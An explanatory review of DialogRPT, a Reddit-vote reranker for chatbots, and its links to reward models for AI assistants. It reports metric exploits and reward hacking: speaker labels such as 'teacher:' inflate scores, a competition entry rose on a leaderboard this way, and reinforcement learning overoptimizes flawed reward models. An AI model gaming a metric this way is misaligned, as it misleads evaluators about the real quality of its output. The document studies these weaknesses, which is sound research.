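The level of the raw scores determines how much feedback affects the ranking. When they are very low, the sigmoid is nearly proportional to $e^h$, so a difference of 2 makes one feedback score about seven times the other, and feedback can outweigh human-likeness. When they are very high, every feedback score is close to 1, and human-likeness determines the ranking almost entirely. The general level of the raw scores can vary between contexts, so the balance between making sense and being popular may vary unintentionally. The human-likeness scores have the same weakness.

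The 79.2% agreement with judges suggests that the problem was not severe on that test. A single set of fitted weights could correct an imbalance that was the same in every context, but not one that changes with the context. In a product, such errors would be hard to notice because each ranking looks reasonable by itself.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, analyzed the same problem in preference models for AI assistants. Their solution is to choose a reference response for each context and subtract its raw score before applying the sigmoid:

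$$\sigma\big(h(c,r) - h(c,r_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Any number added to all the scores for a context cancels out. The result is the predicted chance that the response would beat the reference. If a reference response in the example above had a raw feedback score of 0, lowering all three scores by 2 would leave A at 0.2 and B at 0.7, and A would still win.

The reference sets the standard that a response has to meet. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used them to estimate the 85th-percentile score. If the judgments are independent for any given response, multiplying the resulting probabilities gives the chance that the response is good in every respect. In their experiments, training on these combined scores improved a language model's helpfulness and harmlessness together more than training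 on the sum of the raw scores did.

A chatbot that already has a list of candidate replies can scale each reply's scores against the others in the list. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on several rewards at once. For each reward, it subtracts the average for the responses to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation before weighting and adding the results. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a paper on choosing lists of recommendations, instead rescales each score so that the worst option in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. It raises the lowest values slightly above 0 and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, so a single low score pulls down the combined score.

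For DialogRPT, this rescaling would have to use the raw scores, because the sigmoid distorts the differences between the printed ones. Stretching the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 also exaggerates tiny differences when all the candidates are almost equally human-like.

Liu and colleagues also found that giving a goal more weight often fails when another goal is much easier to achieve. A more reliable method was to reward the easier goal only after the response passed a threshold on the more important one. A chatbot could similarly ignore predicted upvotes until a response is human-like enough.

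### "Can we restart 2020?"

The code page's "Can we restart 2020?" demonstration uses the Updown model alone, without human-likeness. Microsoft Research also prints DialoGPT's own score for each response, which the table sets beside the Updown score for five of the ten responses:

| Response | DialoGPT's score | Updown score | Place after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think we should go back to the beginning, and start from the beginning." | 0.383 | 0.431 | 1 |
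| "I think I'll just sit here and wait for 2020" | 0.227 | 0.429 | 2 |
| "Yes, we can." | 0.496 | 0.302 | 6 |
| "It's been a while since we've seen a good reboot." | 0.351 | 0.283 | 7 |
| "I'm down" | 0.463 | 0.168 | 9 |

The two replies that DialoGPT ranked highest of the ten, "Yes, we can." and "I'm down", fell to sixth and ninth place. Gao and colleagues wanted this correction because both replies are bland.

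The new winner is longer but not obviously better. It repeats "the beginning" and mostly restates the user's question. The reply about a reboot came seventh, although it jokingly treats the year as a film franchise. The runner-up scored almost the same as the winner but makes little sense if 2020 has already begun. The code page gives a command to run the same demonstration with the full ensemble but shows no results, so it is unclear whether human-likeness would have changed the order.

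## Independent tests of DialogRPT against human ratings

In their own test, Gao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.518 between the full ensemble's scores and the judges' preferences. They had fitted the ensemble's weights to judgments of the same kind, so it was unclear how well the ensemble would do with other conversations, chatbots and raters.

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 automatic metrics, including DialogRPT, on ten sets of dialogue that people had rated. These metrics are programs that score a chatbot's replies in place of human raters, whom developers can't afford to hire every time they change a setting.

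### Turns, dialogues and systems

Yeh and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, whereas Spearman's compares only their order. A negative value means that people tended to give lower ratings to the replies with higher scores.

They calculated it at three levels. Each data point is a single reply at the *turn level*, a whole conversation at the *dialogue level*, and a chatbot at the *system level*, where the metric's average score for that chatbot is compared with the raters' average.

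A metric can do badly at the first level and well at the third, because averaging reduces noise. Suppose a metric gives two chatbots average scores of 0.32 and 0.30, and the scores of individual conversations vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.10. If one conversation from each is compared, the better chatbot scores higher only about 56% of the time. If the scores are averaged over 200 conversations each, it scores higher about 98% of the time. Such a metric could help a developer compare two chatbots, but it would be of little help to a chatbot choosing its next reply.

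### The results

The table compares DialogRPT with USL-H, a metric that combines three models that estimate whether a reply is well formed, whether it follows from the context, and how probable its wording is. An asterisk marks correlations that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Conversations (source of the ratings) | Level | DialogRPT | USL-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat (USR) | Turn | 0.120 | 0.322 |
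| PersonaChat (USR) | Turn | −0.064* | 0.495 |
| ConvAI2 (GRADE) | Turn | 0.137 | 0.443 |
| EmpatheticDialogue (GRADE) | Turn | 0.211 | 0.293 |
| DailyDialog (GRADE) | Turn | 0.000* | 0.108* |
| DailyDialog (HolisticEval) | Turn | 0.283 | 0.486 |
| DailyDialog (PredictiveEngage) | Turn | 0.489 | 0.688 |
| Twitter (DSTC6) | Turn | 0.170 | 0.217 |
| Chats with Meena and Mitsuku (FED) | Turn | −0.118 | 0.201 |
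| Chats with Meena and Mitsuku (FED) | Dialogue | −0.221 | 0.073* |
| Chats with 2020-era chatbots (DSTC9) | Dialogue | 0.076 | 0.105 |
| Twitter (DSTC6) | System | 0.567 | 0.811 |
| Chats with 2020-era chatbots (DSTC9) | System | 0.685 | 0.566* |

DSTC6 and DSTC9 were rounds of a research competition. The other names in brackets are rival metrics, whose developers collected eight of the ten sets. Metrics tended to do best on the sets their own developers had used, and DialogRPT had no such set here. Two of the three researchers, Eskenazi and Mehri, had also developed USR and FED. USL-H is a fairer comparison for DialogRPT because it had no such set either, although it was trained on DailyDialog conversations.

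USL-H and USR both correlated more strongly with human ratings than DialogRPT did on all nine turn-level tests. DialogRPT's correlation of 0.120 on TopicalChat means its scores account for about 1.4% of the variation in the ratings. Even BLEU, which counts the word sequences a reply shares with one human-written answer, reached 0.216 on that set. DialogRPT's only result close to Gao and colleagues' 0.518 was 0.489, on one of the DailyDialog sets.

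DialogRPT's best result is its system-level correlation of 0.685 on DSTC9, the third highest of 13 metrics, but it comes from very few chatbots. Yeh and colleagues report 20 systems for DSTC9 and 11 for DSTC6. They probably swapped the two numbers, because they mark USL-H's DSTC9 correlation of 0.566 as not significant, which would be correct with 11 systems but not 20. With 11 systems, the 95% confidence interval around 0.685 runs from about 0.14 to 0.91. Correlations from the smaller datasets are even less reliable. DialogRPT's was 0.944 for the five systems in TopicalChat and −0.311 for the four in ConvAI2.

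Weak results were common among automatic dialogue metrics. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) concluded that the newer metrics cover few aspects of quality, generalize poorly and do not correlate strongly with human judgment. They also noted that people often give the same utterance quite different ratings, which limits how strongly any metric can correlate with those ratings.

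### Why the correlations fell so far below 0.518

DialogRPT learned from Reddit, so unfamiliar conversations are an obvious suspect. The three DailyDialog sets allow a rough check, because they all start from the same collection of everyday conversations:

| Source of the ratings | Who or what produced the replies | Messages of context | What raters scored | DialogRPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | A neural generator and a retrieval system | 2 | Overall quality | 0.000* |
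| HolisticEval | An older, LSTM-based generator | 1 | Coherence with the context | 0.283 |
| PredictiveEngage | An LSTM-based generator and people | 1 | Overall quality | 0.489 |

The correlation ranges from zero to nearly 0.5 within the same type of conversation. Twitter is probably the source most like Reddit, and DialogRPT's correlation there was only 0.170. Domain may still matter, but it can't be the main reason for the differences.

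Raters for the dataset in the second row scored only coherence, and DialogRPT's correlation with their scores was higher than on most of the sets with overall ratings. This is also evidence against the idea that DialogRPT did badly because raters were scoring coherence instead of appeal.

A better explanation for the three rows is how much the replies differ in quality. The PredictiveEngage set mixes human replies with those of a weak generator, and DialogRPT's human-likeness models learned to tell human and generated replies apart. USL-H and USR also did far better on the last two sets than on the first. FED fits the pattern because its replies come from stronger chatbots, including Google's Meena, and DialogRPT's correlation there is negative.

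PersonaChat is an exception. Its replies also came from older generators, and its ratings were fairly predictable, since USL-H reached a correlation of 0.495, yet DialogRPT's correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Yeh and colleagues also separated generated replies from those retrieved from a stock of existing sentences. If machine-written text were the main difficulty, DialogRPT should have done well on the retrieved replies, but its correlation was −0.009 for those and −0.082 for generated ones.

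Long contexts do not seem to explain DialogRPT's weak correlations with human ratings, although its training examples contained at most 50 tokens and the average context is 86.5 words in FED and 236.3 in TopicalChat. The contexts in GRADE's DailyDialog set average only 24.5 words, and DialogRPT's correlation there was zero. When Yeh and colleagues grouped the replies by length of context, DialogRPT's correlation rose with length. They attribute this to GPT-2, the language model design behind DialogRPT, which they consider better at long text than the designs behind most other metrics. That explanation is doubtful because DialogRPT never trained on long text. The correlation may have risen because the longer groups contain different kinds of conversation.

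The tests also differ in which replies they compare. Gao and colleagues' judges chose between two replies to the same message, while a turn-level correlation compares replies to many different messages. Because of how DialogRPT was trained, its scores are comparable only between replies to the same message. For example, it might give the good and bad replies to one message 0.6 and 0.5, and those to another message 0.2 and 0.1, while raters give each good reply a 4 and each bad one a 2. DialogRPT would have ranked both pairs correctly, but the correlation over the four replies would be only 0.24.

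This effect could account for a good part of the gap, and it would matter much less for reranking than the table suggests. Yeh and colleagues do not give correlations within each context, so we can't tell how large the effect is from their figures. They also tested only the combined score, which leaves open whether the ensemble's fixed weights caused the gap.

### Testing the five models separately

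Vasselli and Watanabe (2024), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, tested parts of DialogRPT separately. They used 100 DailyDialog conversations, each with the real reply and eight machine-written ones, which people had rated for content, grammar and relevance. They compared the content ratings with the combined score of the three feedback models, the grammar ratings with the model for machine-written fakes, and the relevance ratings with the model for random fakes. They also tested UniEval, a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a reply, and GPT-4, which they asked to grade each reply, for comparison.

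| Spearman correlation with human ratings | Content | Grammar | Relevance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | −0.013 | −0.115 | 0.233 | −0.024 |
| UniEval | 0.387 | 0.170 | 0.535 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4 | 0.490 | 0.564 | 0.719 | 0.703 |

GPT-4's 0.703 rules out one excuse for DialogRPT, that the ratings were too inconsistent for any metric to match.

The feedback models did no better than chance. Vasselli and Watanabe describe good content as interesting and engaging, which is close to what Gao and colleagues hoped to measure with votes and replies. The result therefore weakens the argument that DialogRPT failed in other tests because people were rating something else.

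Only the model for detecting random fakes worked, and its modest success disappeared in the combined score. Different weights would have helped on this set, mainly by reducing the influence of the other four models. The Updown model alone might have done better than the three feedback models together, but Vasselli and Watanabe tested only the combination. They also pooled replies to different messages, whose scores lack a common scale, and this may have lowered these figures too.

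### Speaker labels and jumbled words

Vasselli and Watanabe's second experiment avoids the problem of scale by comparing two replies to the same message. They altered or replaced the real reply and measured the percentage of cases in which the new reply scored at least as high as the original, so a lower percentage is better.

| Change to the real reply | DialogRPT | UniEval | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
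| "user:" added in front | 100% | 7% | 67% |
| "teacher:" added in front | 99% | 7% | 17% |
| Words jumbled | 80% | 1% | 2% |
| Random words repeated | 62% | 0% | 4% |
| Previous message added in front | 66% | 85% | 8% |
| Replaced by the previous message | 19% | 67% | 1% |
| Replaced by "I don't know" | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Replaced by "I don't know, what do you think?" | 43% | 14% | 3% |
| Replaced by "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 49% | 12% | 3% |

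Ties count as successes for the altered reply. That mostly hurts GPT-4, which grades in whole numbers.

DialogRPT ranks "I don't know" low, as its developers intended, placing it above the real reply only 15% of the time. Adding "what do you think?" nearly tripled that share, although the longer version is just as uninformative. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that questions tend to gain Depth. A reranker of this kind could replace one stock phrase with another that ends in a question.

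The results for labels and jumbled words are stranger, and the model for detecting machine-written replies may be responsible. It was trained to recognize DialoGPT's replies, which are mostly fluent and presumably seldom begin with "teacher:", so it may rate odd text as human. That would also explain its negative correlation with the grammar ratings. If the program averages the two human-likeness scores, getting the highest possible score from this model would raise the total of a typical reply in Microsoft Research's sample by about a third. Vasselli and Watanabe did not report how each change affected the separate models, so this is only a plausible explanation.

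Such text may be rare among the DialoGPT replies that a chatbot reranks. The weakness matters more when people use DialogRPT to score other systems, whose developers can change the format of their replies.

### A competition for AI teachers

*The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which eight teams built systems to write a teacher's next message to a student. The conversations came from 102 chatrooms where teachers helped people learn English (Hicke, Masand and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses*). The organizers scored all entries with DialogRPT and with BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning a reply is to the real teacher's. Human raters then judged the top three for teaching ability.

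Hicke and colleagues found the weakness with speaker labels while competing. According to Vasselli and Watanabe, they put "teacher:" in front of each reply, and their entry rose five places on the leaderboard. The label would not have helped students learn any more from the replies. Because only the top three entries went on to human raters, a change like this could also determine which entries people rated.

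The winning system, NAISTeacher, used GPT-3.5 to write several candidate messages and DialogRPT to choose among them. Its high automatic score is partly circular, since DialogRPT was used both to choose the replies and to score them. Human raters also ranked it first, which is better evidence that the system worked. Their ranking does not show that the reranking helped, because the system might have won using GPT-3.5's first candidate each time.

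Tack and colleagues concluded that education needs more suitable metrics. *CIKMar (2024)*, a later paper on the same task, reports that DialogRPT returned the same score for each context, so the team left it out of their comparison. A software fault may have caused this, so the failure is weak evidence about how well the model scores replies. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) reports that the 2025 competition moved from writing replies to evaluating them, using measures based on good teaching. The replies came from models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, responding to students who had made a mistake in mathematics or become confused.

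### Use in a chatbot

Of DialogRPT's scores, *Proto* kept only the one for human-likeness. The paper gives three examples of the responses this score selected, beside those selected by Proto's second ranker, a poly-encoder. Like ConveRT, a poly-encoder compares lists of numbers that represent the conversation and each candidate.

In one example, the user had said they play tennis. The poly-encoder chose a dictionary-style definition of tennis as a racket sport, while DialogRPT chose a reply that called it a great sport and mentioned playing with friends, which a chatbot can't truthfully claim to do. In another, the user had said it was nice that Ariana Grande had won two awards. The poly-encoder chose a reply about a further award, and DialogRPT chose one that said she deserved it and praised her talents. DialogRPT's choices sound more like conversation, but three examples that the developers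 picked themselves can't show how often that is true.

### Rewards, offensive replies and false ones

None of these projects trained a chatbot to maximize DialogRPT's score, and there is little published evidence of what would happen if someone did. Vasselli and Watanabe found that adding a speaker label raised the score of almost every reply. Because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the reward, this suggests that the chatbot would quickly learn to add speaker labels. DialoGPT's developers had a similar problem when they used reverse perplexity as a reward and the model began repeating the user's sentence.

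There is also little evidence on whether predicted upvotes favor offensive, one-sided or false replies. The ratings in these tests cover overall quality, coherence, content, grammar and relevance, and a false but interesting reply could score well on all of them. *Proto*'s developers believed that both of their rankers tended to penalize factual errors, because both had passed over the reply that credited Roger Federer with inventing ping pong, but they also listed factually incorrect replies among those that reranking failed to remove. They used the human-likeness scoring, so their experience is not evidence about votes.

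Vasselli and Watanabe's method would suit this question. Researchers could write pairs of replies to the same message that differ only in whether a claim is true or an insult is present, then count how often the Updown model scores the false or insulting reply higher. Comparing replies to the same message would avoid the problem of scale, and testing the Updown model alone would keep the human-likeness models from obscuring the result.

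## From Reddit votes to preference models for AI assistants

In September 2020, the month DialogRPT appeared, OpenAI researchers published a model with almost the same design in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They also took their texts from Reddit, using posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. The researchers did not use the posts' votes in training. Instead, they hired people to compare summaries of the same post, trained this model, called a reward model, on their choices, and used it to train a language model to write better summaries.

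### The same design with different judges

Both rankers start from a language model trained to imitate Reddit users. Each has a new final layer that converts the network's representation of a text into a single number, and both are trained with the same pairwise loss. They differ mostly in their data.

| | DialogRPT's Updown model | Reward model by Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 355 million | 1.3 or 6.7 billion |
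| Training pairs | 40.7 million | about 65,000 |
| Texts in a pair | Two replies by Reddit users | Two summaries, many of them machine-written |
| Judges | Reddit users who chose to vote | Hired and trained labelers |
| Question the judges answer | None in particular | Which summary conveys the post better? |
| Use | Choosing among finished replies | Training the model that writes the summaries |

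Reddit voters have no instructions and may have seen a comment's score before voting. The labelers for "Learning to summarize from human feedback" received paid training and discussed difficult cases with the researchers. They wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguous wording. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

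This care was a response to the earlier summarization experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, in which labelers had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined quality by their own judgment and trained the labelers to match it. Unlike upvotes, which measure what Reddit's readers liked, these labels measure what a few researchers at OpenAI meant by a good summary.

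Stiennon and colleagues usually asked only one labeler about each comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, although taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They also found it worth keeping labelers' less confident answers in the training data. The Stanford researchers, who used votes, got better results when they kept only pairs with a large difference in score. This may be because a hesitant labeler has read both texts, whereas a small gap in votes may only mean that fewer people saw one of the comments.

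The model still learned shortcuts when the judges were hired. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model had learned to overvalue length, which also somewhat predicts votes on Reddit.

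### Choosing a response or training the writer

DialogRPT chooses among replies that another model has already written. A reward model can do the same, and researchers then call the procedure *best-of-n*. Stiennon and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning instead. For a summary $y$ of a post $x$, the reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

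where $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point, partly because the reward model is reliable only for the kind of summary it has seen. The average reward is highest when

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same number to the scores of all summaries of one post multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so the result does not change. The lack of a common scale, which makes DialogRPT's scores hard to compare across conversations, therefore does no harm to this objective.

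The formula also resembles DialogRPT's ensemble, which multiplies predicted feedback by human-likeness. The formula multiplies a function of the reward by the summary's original probability. In both, the second factor penalizes texts that score well on the first but look nothing like normal writing.

The penalty was mild, however. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main experiments, so at the optimum, a one-point lead in reward would multiply a summary's relative probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Actual training stops far short of this, but it can still strongly favor summaries that the reward model overrates. Choosing the best of 16 responses changes the probabilities much less, since it can make any response at most 16 times as likely.

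Stiennon and colleagues varied how much they trained a summarization model against an early version of their reward model. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, labelers liked the summaries less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

Using a reward model to pick the best of several answers can also work better than using it for reinforcement learning. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods in *WebGPT*, using the same reward model and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to search the web and answer questions. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers to an ordinary answer from the same model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning, the figure was 58%, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-64. Nakano and colleagues suggest that many attempts help when the model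 has to look for information, and that reinforcement learning exploits the reward model's errors more easily.

At the end of their paper, Gao and colleagues proposed using DialogRPT's score as a reward for reinforcement learning. Putting a speaker label in front of a reply was enough to raise that score, so such training would have needed a strong penalty for departing from DialoGPT's usual style.

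The results with labelers justified the effort. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%.

### Votes as an intermediate stage

Labeling these summaries took thousands of hours, and researchers at Anthropic looked for a way to need fewer labels. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called *preference model pretraining* between ordinary language training and training on expensive labels. In this stage, the model learns from millions of comparisons that need no paid labeling.

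| Source | Training pairs | Text treated as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher vote score |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The text after an editor undid suspected vandalism |

Reddit therefore supplied only about 13% of the combined data. As in DialogRPT, the two comments in a Reddit pair answered the same message. Askell and colleagues took them from subreddits they considered high quality, including r/askscience, r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview, and removed comments by bots. They describe no limit on the time between the two comments and no minimum gap in votes, so their pairs seem to have been less protected than DialogRPT's against the advantage of early comments. However, the pairs came from more carefully chosen communities.

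For Stack Exchange, they did require a gap. An answer's score was $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. Leaving acceptance aside, answers with 1,020 and 1,000 upvotes both score 10 and can't form a pair, while answers with 15 and 1 score 4 and 1 and can. DialogRPT's minimum lead of 20 votes would allow the first pair and exclude the second.

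Askell and colleagues then trained the models on small sets of more specific judgments. These were Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, HellaSwag, in which the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday event, and five sets of moral judgments. With the extra stage, the models needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy. The benefit was larger with 500 training pairs than with 5,000. It appeared in models with more than about a billion parameters, so a model the size of DialogRPT would apparently have gained little.

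Each of the three sources helped on its own. The Wikipedia result is surprising because undoing vandalism has little to do with summarizing a post about someone's relationship. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from training to tell good text from bad, and that votes are one of several ways to provide that training. In a related test, Askell and colleagues combined a summary ranker pretrained on Reddit with one pretrained on Stack Exchange, which improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

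### Rankings that the model had to unlearn

The obvious way to use votes is to train the model to score the more popular answer higher. Askell and colleagues had more success with a cruder signal. If answer A had beaten answer B, they made two new pairs out of the original one:

- A with the label "good" should score higher than A with the label "bad".
- B with the label "bad" should score higher than B with the label "good".

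Let $g(A)$ be the score of A labeled good minus the score of A labeled bad. The loss for the two new pairs is then

$$-\log \sigma(g(A)) - \log \sigma(-g(B)),$$

compared with $-\log \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$ for the original pair. The model no longer compares A with B. It classifies each answer separately as good or bad.

Averaged over the later tests, this version was 5 percentage points more accurate than the ranked one after 500 pairs of specific judgments, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000. The result surprised some of the researchers. Their explanation is that a ranking teaches the model a detailed order of many texts, much of which is wrong for the next task and has to be unlearned, while a rough division into good and bad leaves it less to unlearn.

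They tested this explanation by putting 676 meaningless two-letter codes in a random order and training models to predict which of two codes came first. They first trained some models on a version of the order scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. The more scrambled this version was, the more examples the models needed to learn the real order. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, the first stage was worse than no first stage at all. A model that had first learned only which codes were in the top half did about as well as one that had started with a moderately scrambled order.

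A ranking is therefore the better preparation if it largely agrees with the final judgments. The cruder labels worked better, which suggests that the vote rankings did not agree closely enough with those judgments. But this is only weak evidence about how well votes track the quality of a chatbot's replies, because most of the tests concerned morality or common sense, where there is little reason to expect the order of popular comments to apply.

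A second finding concerns the loss. When Askell and colleagues pretrained on Reddit with the pairwise loss alone, the model had a small advantage at first but fell behind a model without this stage as it saw more of the specific judgments. Extra training in imitating the better comments made almost no difference by itself. Adding the two losses together gave a consistent improvement:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pairs}} + L_{\text{imitation}}.$$

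They suspect that the pairwise loss alone rewards trivial features, such as a text's length or how common its words are, and that predicting every word helps the model keep learning from the language itself. Gao and colleagues trained DialogRPT with only the pairwise loss. It learned more than trivial features, but some of what it learned may have been specific to Reddit, which would help explain its weak results on other conversations.

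### Human text against machine text

Askell and colleagues also tried pairs much like those used to train DialogRPT's human-likeness model. They kept the better Reddit comment in each pair and replaced the worse one with a comment written by a language model trained to imitate the better ones. Pretraining on these pairs helped significantly more on HellaSwag, and somewhat more on the summary comparisons, than pretraining on pairs of human comments. Results on the moral judgments were mixed.

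Machines wrote all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries, while people wrote all the moral examples. Askell and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the pattern. If so, the pattern agrees with DialogRPT's test with human judges, in which human-likeness contributed far more than predicted votes did.

Another of their experiments shows the limits of detecting machine-written text. They trained models to tell human text from machine text word by word and used them to rank 100 machine-written answers to each question on a test of missing words. The detectors did worse than the language model's own probabilities. An ideal detector, trained on equal amounts of both kinds of text, estimates

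$$D = \frac{P_{\text{human}}}{P_{\text{human}} + P_{\text{machine}}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P_{\text{human}} = \frac{D}{1-D}\, P_{\text{machine}}.$$

The detector only measures how much more often people write an answer than the machine does. To find the answer people are most likely to write, a ranker must also use the machine's own probability. Suppose the machine writes answer X with probability 0.04 and answer Y with probability 0.001, and the detector scores them 0.4 and 0.8 for looking human. People then write X with probability of about 0.027 and Y with probability 0.004, so X is the more likely human answer despite its lower score.

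The most likely human answer is usually right when the task is to fill in a missing word, but in conversation it may be "I don't know". This correction would therefore bring back some of the blandness that reranking was meant to remove. DialogRPT's ensemble leaves out the generator's probability, which may be the better choice for a chatbot.

### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic kept the extra stage when it trained an assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) put all their preference models through this stage, using the same three sources. So upvotes indirectly influenced the reward that trained this assistant.

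The final stage used people's judgments of the assistant's own responses. Crowdworkers talked with the assistant, saw two possible responses at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. If they reused all the earlier pairs, they had about 50 free comparisons for every paid one. They do not report how the preference models would have done without the free comparisons, so it is unknown how much votes contributed to the finished assistant.

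Reddit users can't rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a single vote count would mix the two. A downvote may mean that a comment is false, cruel, off-topic or merely unpopular. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa.

Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers far less guidance than Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. They were told that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred responses with broken web links, so paying them did not ensure that they checked what they read. Links also go with higher scores on Reddit, where Gao and colleagues found "url" among the words in well-upvoted replies.

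The preference models inherited this weakness. In one test, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better of two responses admits to not knowing and suggests a search. The worse one is fluent but contains several errors, such as giving the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The preference models scored the worse response much higher. People at Anthropic had written both responses, which may have made them unusual for models trained on machine-written text. Still, a ranker that has learned to penalize "I don't know" needs some way to detect when that is the honest answer.

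### Votes and labels side by side

The Stanford researchers offered SHP, their collection of Reddit comment pairs, as training data for reward models. They chose 18 subreddits where people ask questions and value useful answers, such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice, and required at least one net upvote for each comment. They present SHP, in which a crowd ranks answers written by people, as a complement to HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's comparisons, in which individuals rank machine answers. They trained their own preference models, SteamSHP, on both SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

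SHP's documentation is inconsistent about the rule meant to correct for the advantage of early comments. In the explanation of the method and the description of the field that records the time difference, the preferred comment must be the later one, but in the list of selection rules it must be "no later than" the other. The list is probably wrong, because its version would not correct for that advantage. Users of the data can check, since every pair includes the times when both comments were written.

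Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used both datasets in the same experiment in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, which allows a rough comparison of votes and labels. They drew 20,000 examples from each dataset and trained several kinds of preference model. Each model then picked the best of 16 responses by a small language model, and Claude 2, an AI model by Anthropic, compared the pick with a random response from the same 16. A model that picked at random would win half the time.

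| Type of preference model | Trained on HH-RLHF (labels) | Trained on SHP (votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Combines features scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Combines features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |

The standard models learned directly from the texts, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error. For the other models, a language model first scored each response on 13 features, such as relevance, factuality and readability. A simple formula then weighted these scores and the response's length to predict which response people had preferred. With this method, training on labels produced a much better ranker than training on votes. Response length was particularly useful for predicting votes.

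The two datasets differed in their prompts as well as in the source of their preferences, so votes alone do not explain the gap. A small language model may write 16 poor answers to a question for engineers, which leaves little to choose from. In addition, the judge was an AI assistant, whose standards are probably closer to those of Anthropic's crowdworkers than to those of Reddit voters.

The choice of test can hide this kind of difference. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) instructs an AI judge to predict which answer to an SHP question readers are more likely to upvote, with a note that people also upvote what is interesting or entertaining. A model can do well on that test by being amusing. For harmlessness, the judge decides directly whether a response is harmful.

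### The top-voted answer against the machine's

WebGPT offers a different test of Reddit votes against labelers' judgments. Its questions came mostly from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues trained its reward model on about 16,000 comparisons by hired labelers. When people then compared WebGPT's best answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers to the same questions, they preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time.

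To make the comparison with Reddit answers fairer, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations from WebGPT's answers and hired new judges, who did not know the detailed criteria used in its training and received only minimal instructions. They still trusted this result less than their comparison with answers written by people using the same web browser, in which labelers preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time. Without citations, judges could hardly check the facts. The judges could often recognize a Reddit answer by its style, and were told not to follow its links. People also come to r/explainlikeimfive for original, simple explanations, which the judges were not asked to look for.

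Nakano and colleagues add that many questions there only ever receive a few careless answers. The top-voted answer may be the best of three poor ones, so voters may have chosen correctly even when labelers preferred the model's answer. The 69% is therefore a good reason not to train an assistant to imitate top-voted answers, but it is limited evidence about whether votes can train a ranker, which needs only the order of the answers. Testing that order would require asking labelers to compare the top-voted answer with the ones below it.

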